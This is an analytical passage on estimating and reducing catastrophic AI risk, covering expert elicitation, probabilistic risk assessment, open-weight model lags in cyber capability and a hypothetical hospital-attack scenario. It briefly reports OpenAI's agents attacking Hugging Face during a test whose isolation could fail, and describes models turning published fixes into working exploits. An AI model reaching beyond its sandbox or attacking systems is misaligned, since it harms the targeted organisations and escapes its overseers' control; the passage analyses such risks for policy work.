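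There is no record of AI catastrophes, and a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe have existed for five years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the probability of avoiding one for all five years would be 95%. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability would still be 59%. A longer record would not solve the problem if the systems kept changing, because years with older models might be weak evidence about the next one. There could never be a record of human extinction, because nobody would survive to compile it.

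The problem is less serious for common harms. Banks can count fraud involving AI, and hospitals can count wrong doses. But analysts can't use counts of small incidents to estimate how often enormous ones happen unless they also know how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger.

Touzet and colleagues suggest using expert estimates when records are missing. They recommend training the experts to give realistic probabilities, choosing people with different backgrounds and following a formal procedure, such as the Delphi method used in the survey of 272 experts. This makes the assumptions visible, so researchers can correct them later. But Brown and Cox point to research in which expert forecasts of political and military events did slightly worse than random guesses. That research did not concern AI, and experts may do better on narrow technical questions, such as whether a model can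 complete one stage of an attack, but those answers can be tested, while estimates for a catastrophe can't be checked in the same way.

Touzet and colleagues also recommend Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst enters a range for each step, such as 10% to 40%, instead of a single figure. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. The simulation shows how uncertain the answer is if the experts' ranges are right, but it adds no evidence about whether they are right.

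Errors in estimating the terms can also be correlated. Suppose each of three terms is equally likely to be half or twice the experts' best guess. If the errors are independent, there is a one in eight chance that all three terms are double, which makes the risk eight times the best guess. If all three errors have the same cause, such as underestimating how fast AI is improving, that chance rises to one in two. Touzet and colleagues include methods for representing these correlations, but someone still has to judge how strong they are.

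*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method used for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, in which engineers usually work out how components could fail and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI model has no comparable set of separate parts and can fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

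Their version starts with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, then traces how these could lead to harm. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions and place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A workbook combines the results in a report card.

The bands refer to real probabilities and amounts of harm, so they avoid the main fault of 1-to-5 ratings. Their width also reflects how little anyone knows, but it prevents fine comparisons. If an accident has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would cost between 1 billion and 10 billion, the expected loss is anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the probability might leave the accident in the same band, and the report card would show no improvement.

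Engineers can sometimes avoid estimating an event's frequency by showing that it cannot happen. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each field combines such guarantees with probability estimates. They would like the same for AI, with guarantees for the most severe risks. But developers do not design the inner workings of current models part by part, and cannot explain them well enough to provide strong guarantees. For now, the proposal is mainly a reason to research AI systems that can be proved safe.

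### Using the formula as a checklist

An analyst can also use the terms without multiplying them. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this when they take the multiplication sign to mean that the terms interact. The National Research Council likewise advised the department to keep threat, vulnerability and consequence as a framework while recognising how complex each term is for terrorism.

A checklist needs no frequencies and cannot produce a figure like 31.06%. For OpenAI's test, it would have prompted somebody to ask what the agents could reach if the isolation failed. It should also include questions about how the terms affect each other, such as whether attackers can tell which targets are weak and whether people will use a product more if it is safer. Without those questions, a team could fill in each heading separately and still miss the 100 unpatched organisations.

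A checklist gives no way to compare amounts. A government can use it to see that it should consider both updates and ways to deter criminals, but not to work out that updating half of the unpatched organisations prevents 24 breaches while halving the number of attacks prevents 25. An insurer cannot use it to set a premium, and a regulator cannot use it to check whether a risk is below a legal limit. A checklist is also hard to prove wrong. If someone predicts 6.8 breaches and 50 occur, the mistake is obvious, but a checklist that includes "targeted attacks" will look correct whether 7 breaches occur or 50.

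## Whether to reduce the hazard or society's vulnerability first

If the terms of the formula are independent, the same percentage cut in any of them reduces risk equally, so a government can't decide where to start from the formula alone. The decision depends on how much each term costs to reduce, how soon it can be reduced, and who is able to do it.

Early researchers on catastrophic risk usually started from the hazard, but more recent work focuses more on critical weaknesses in the systems people depend on, as Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for UNDRR.

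### The case for starting with vulnerability

Many measures that make society less vulnerable work against several hazards at once. Suppose a hospital cancels 1,000 treatments whenever its power fails. Storms cut the power once every five years on average, ordinary faults once every ten, and AI-aided attacks on the grid once every twenty. The expected loss is

(0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) × 1,000 = 350 treatments a year.

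Preventing every AI-aided attack would save 50 of these. A generator that keeps 80% of treatments going would save 280, and it would also help if the power failed for a reason nobody had listed.

Some measures that reduce society's vulnerability are narrow, such as a vaccine that works against only one disease. Reducing the hazard can protect more broadly. For example, a developer that decides not to train a more capable model avoids all the dangers that model would have posed, including unforeseen ones.

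Restricting AI can also impede beneficial uses, a drawback that generators and vaccines don't have. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a government may pay for vaccine factories or technical AI safety research and believe it has dealt with the danger, while society remains as fragile as before. They call this "symbolic" safety. In their view, a simple technical fix may also give politicians an excuse to avoid slower and more expensive reforms.

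This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues don't measure how often it happens. Measures to reduce vulnerability can create false security too. Liu and colleagues mention that the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, knowing the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. A public campaign about AI scams could be just as symbolic if banks kept sending money to fraudsters. Liu and colleagues want work on vulnerability to accompany work on hazards, not replace it, and they accept that well-meant reforms could create new risks.

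### How long control at the source lasts

Another argument for preparing society is that dangerous capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. As training gets cheaper, a government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more small developers.

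Companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For cyber capabilities, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would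 take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The lag may not be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's research listing, *Open-weight models*, gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't show a trend.

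A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability when models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

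Still, if these estimates are roughly right, a closed developer's filters and access rules give defenders about half a year before criminals can get similar capabilities without those controls. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. But somebody has to decide to publish an open model's weights, so a rule on publishing them could lengthen the lag if it covered the companies making that decision.

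### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a scheme for using that time. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two stages change which capabilities exist and who can get them. Measures at the other three, called "adaptation", reduce the expected harm from capabilities that have already spread.

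Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing phishing messages to a company's staff and steal its secrets.

| Type of adaptation | Example | Closest term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the dangerous use | Make staff contact details hard to find | Exposure |
| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff to recognise phishing | Vulnerability |
| Remedy the wider effects | Keep false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever gets them | Coping capacity |

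Avoidance fits the formula's terms least closely because it can reduce either exposure or the hazard. Hiding contact details reduces exposure because criminals can reach fewer employees. Threatening criminals with punishment is also avoidance, but it reduces the hazard by making attacks less frequent.

The other two matches have exceptions too. Bernardi and colleagues classify limits on how many employees can open sensitive files as a defence, but these limits also reduce exposure, because a criminal who deceives a random employee is less likely to reach the files. They classify backup power for hospitals as a remedy, but it could equally count as reducing vulnerability, like the paper charts that keep a hospital running without computers.

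The biggest mismatch is in their example of people gradually losing control to AI systems that make important decisions. The defences in that example include alignment, or making sure AI systems act as people wish, but the disaster formula would place alignment under hazard.

These differences arise because the scheme sorts measures by when they interrupt the path to harm, while the formula sorts them by what they change. The scheme helps planners find gaps. A government preparing for election manipulation, for instance, might think of laws against interference and tools that detect fake videos, but forget to decide when it would rerun a vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. To calculate how much each measure would help, an analyst still needs to work out which term of the formula it changes.

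### The case for starting with the hazard

The disaster researchers who argued in 1976 for starting with vulnerability were mostly concerned with events that nobody could prevent. Zanotti and colleagues note that people can't stop a volcano from erupting but can sometimes remove a technological hazard altogether. Several countries did this by banning asbestos. An AI system is also a product, and people can choose not to build it.

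Changing one widely used model can protect everyone that model endangers. Reducing vulnerability, by contrast, takes the cooperation of thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies, and the slowest to act may be the most at risk.

A national ban gives much less protection against a dangerous AI model than against asbestos. Banning asbestos protects a country's builders from new asbestos even if its neighbours keep using it, but a criminal can run a banned model abroad and attack the country's hospitals over the internet. In both cases, a ban leaves the existing hazard in place, whether that is asbestos in people's walls or copies of a model that people have downloaded.

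Zanotti and colleagues give carbon dioxide as a harder case than asbestos. Many countries emit it, the activities that produce it are useful, and each country bears only part of the harm from its own emissions. Advanced AI is similar in these respects, but fewer organisations can build the most capable models than can burn fuel, which makes agreement among them easier, at least until training becomes cheaper.

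One developer's restraint doesn't remove the hazard if others continue. Suppose five companies can each build the same dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten companies, it is about 11%. Real companies watch each other, so one company's restraint might encourage the others to hold back too, or give them a reason to hurry.

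In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically to find such flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model under controlled conditions.

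Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3, which gave its partners two weeks to prepare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable cyber models. By October, Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities.

Withholding open models also keeps them from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

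The argument for reducing the hazard first is strongest if AI systems become more capable than the people and software defending against them. Staff training and software updates may not stop a system that can find weaknesses the defenders don't know about and cannot understand. Liu and colleagues accept that people can deal with a few extreme hazards only at the source.

Recent security work on the Firefox browser offers some evidence against this pessimism. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

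Mozilla is judging its own product, and the number of bugs it fixed doesn't show how many remain. It also has a full-time security team, which many hospitals don't. Most importantly, it had access to one of the most capable models available. Its success therefore suggests that defenders can do well when their AI is at least as good as the attackers', but not that they could hold off a system more capable than their own. They also couldn't rely on their own AI's advice if it were the attacker.

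### Where attention goes

Bernardi and colleagues say that efforts to reduce risks from more advanced AI mostly try to change the systems' capabilities, while efforts to reduce risks from more modest systems rely more on adaptation. They don't quantify this for AI, but for comparison they cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The division of climate finance doesn't establish the right share for AI.

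Counting papers by subject doesn't settle whether to reduce the hazard or vulnerability first. Sundaram and Mani describe an analysis that groups papers on existential risk by the references they share. AI forms one group, and global resilience and food security form another. A paper on training safer models and one on protecting power grids from AI could both fall into the AI group, even though the first addresses the hazard and the second addresses vulnerability.

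In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 684 federal documents on AI with the vulnerability ratings from the survey of 272 experts. The documents included laws, executive orders and bills that Congress had not passed, and the last major activity on each took place between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. For each of 14 sectors and 24 risks, it recorded whether a document didn't mention the sector or risk, mentioned it briefly, or described specific governance measures in some detail.

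| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those mentions that are detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Experts gave finance the highest possible median rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. One of these is fraud, yet only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Public administration received much more attention, although its median rating exceeded 4 for only three risks.

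To compare ratings with coverage, Hung and colleagues convert both to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract:

gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

Finance has a rating of 5 and a share of 20% for fraud, so its gap is 0.80. Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared gaps. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. For example, gaps of 0 and 0.8 for two risks would give a score of 0.57, while two gaps of 0.4 would give 0.4. But squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that got too much attention could score the same as one that got too little.

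A second version of the score also accounts for how detailed the documents are. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on that version.

Hung and colleagues warn that the scores can only be used to rank sectors. A gap of zero for finance and fraud would require every document on fraud to mention finance, even a law about cheating in exams. The collection also leaves out most general laws, though banks and hospitals already have to follow many general rules on fraud, privacy and safety. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. The researchers who chose the AI model to classify the documents had compared it with human reviewers on only six documents.

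The study therefore shows that federal AI documents give relatively little coverage to two sectors that experts consider vulnerable. It doesn't show how the government divides its effort between reducing the hazard and reducing vulnerability. A document that mentions hospitals might restrict the AI systems that companies can sell them, which reduces the hazard, or fund their software updates, which reduces vulnerability. To find out, researchers would have to classify the measures in each document by which term of the risk formula they change.

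### Six months before an open model arrives

The same cyber threat can call for different priorities, depending on how much time people have and what they control. In a hypothetical case, closed AI models can already write attacks on hospital software, but their developers' safeguards limit criminals to two attacks a month on a country's hospitals. In six months, a company will publish an open model with the same ability, and attacks will rise to 20 a month. Half of the attacks on hospitals with old software succeed, compared with 10% after the hospitals update it.

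The table gives the expected number of successful attacks over two years. For simplicity, all the hospitals finish updating at the same time.

| | No updates | Updates take 18 months | Updates take 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model arrives after 6 months | 186 | 138 | 40 |
| Open model arrives after 12 months | 132 | 84 | 30 |

If the hospitals can update in four months, updates alone prevent 146 successful attacks, while a six-month delay alone prevents 54. If the updates take 18 months, they prevent only 48, slightly fewer than the delay. Over three years, however, the slow updates would prevent 144, provided the hospitals kept their software up to date, while the delay would still prevent only 54.

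It makes sense for a developer to start with the hazard, because it can act on that directly. If the company with the open model waited two weeks, as Z.ai did, it would prevent about four successful attacks. A developer can also help software makers before it releases a model. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. But a developer can't install updates on a hospital's computers.

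A hospital has almost no influence over when the open model arrives. It can only reduce its vulnerability and exposure or prepare to recover, and speed matters. The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

A hospital can install every update on the day it comes out and still be too late, because software makers sometimes publish the code for a fix before they send users the update, and attackers can study that code. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Only the software maker can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending the update. Until the update arrives, the hospital can disconnect its most important machines from the internet and keep backups.

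A government can reduce both the hazard and society's vulnerability, but not equally fast. Hung and colleagues found that several federal documents on AI took more than a year to go from proposal to law, and one took 664 days. A law that took that long would come into force more than a year after the open model. Money for backups and emergency updates could reach hospitals sooner if an agency already had the power to spend it.

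With several years to prepare, the government could replace old hospital software and negotiate rules with other countries on publishing dangerous models. Those rules would need to cover open models to affect this threat. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open ones so far.

If the government can persuade the company to wait six months, it should start the hospital updates without waiting for the negotiations to finish. With the delay, it can expect 84 successful attacks over two years if it carries out the 18-month updates, and 132 if it leaves the hospitals as they are.
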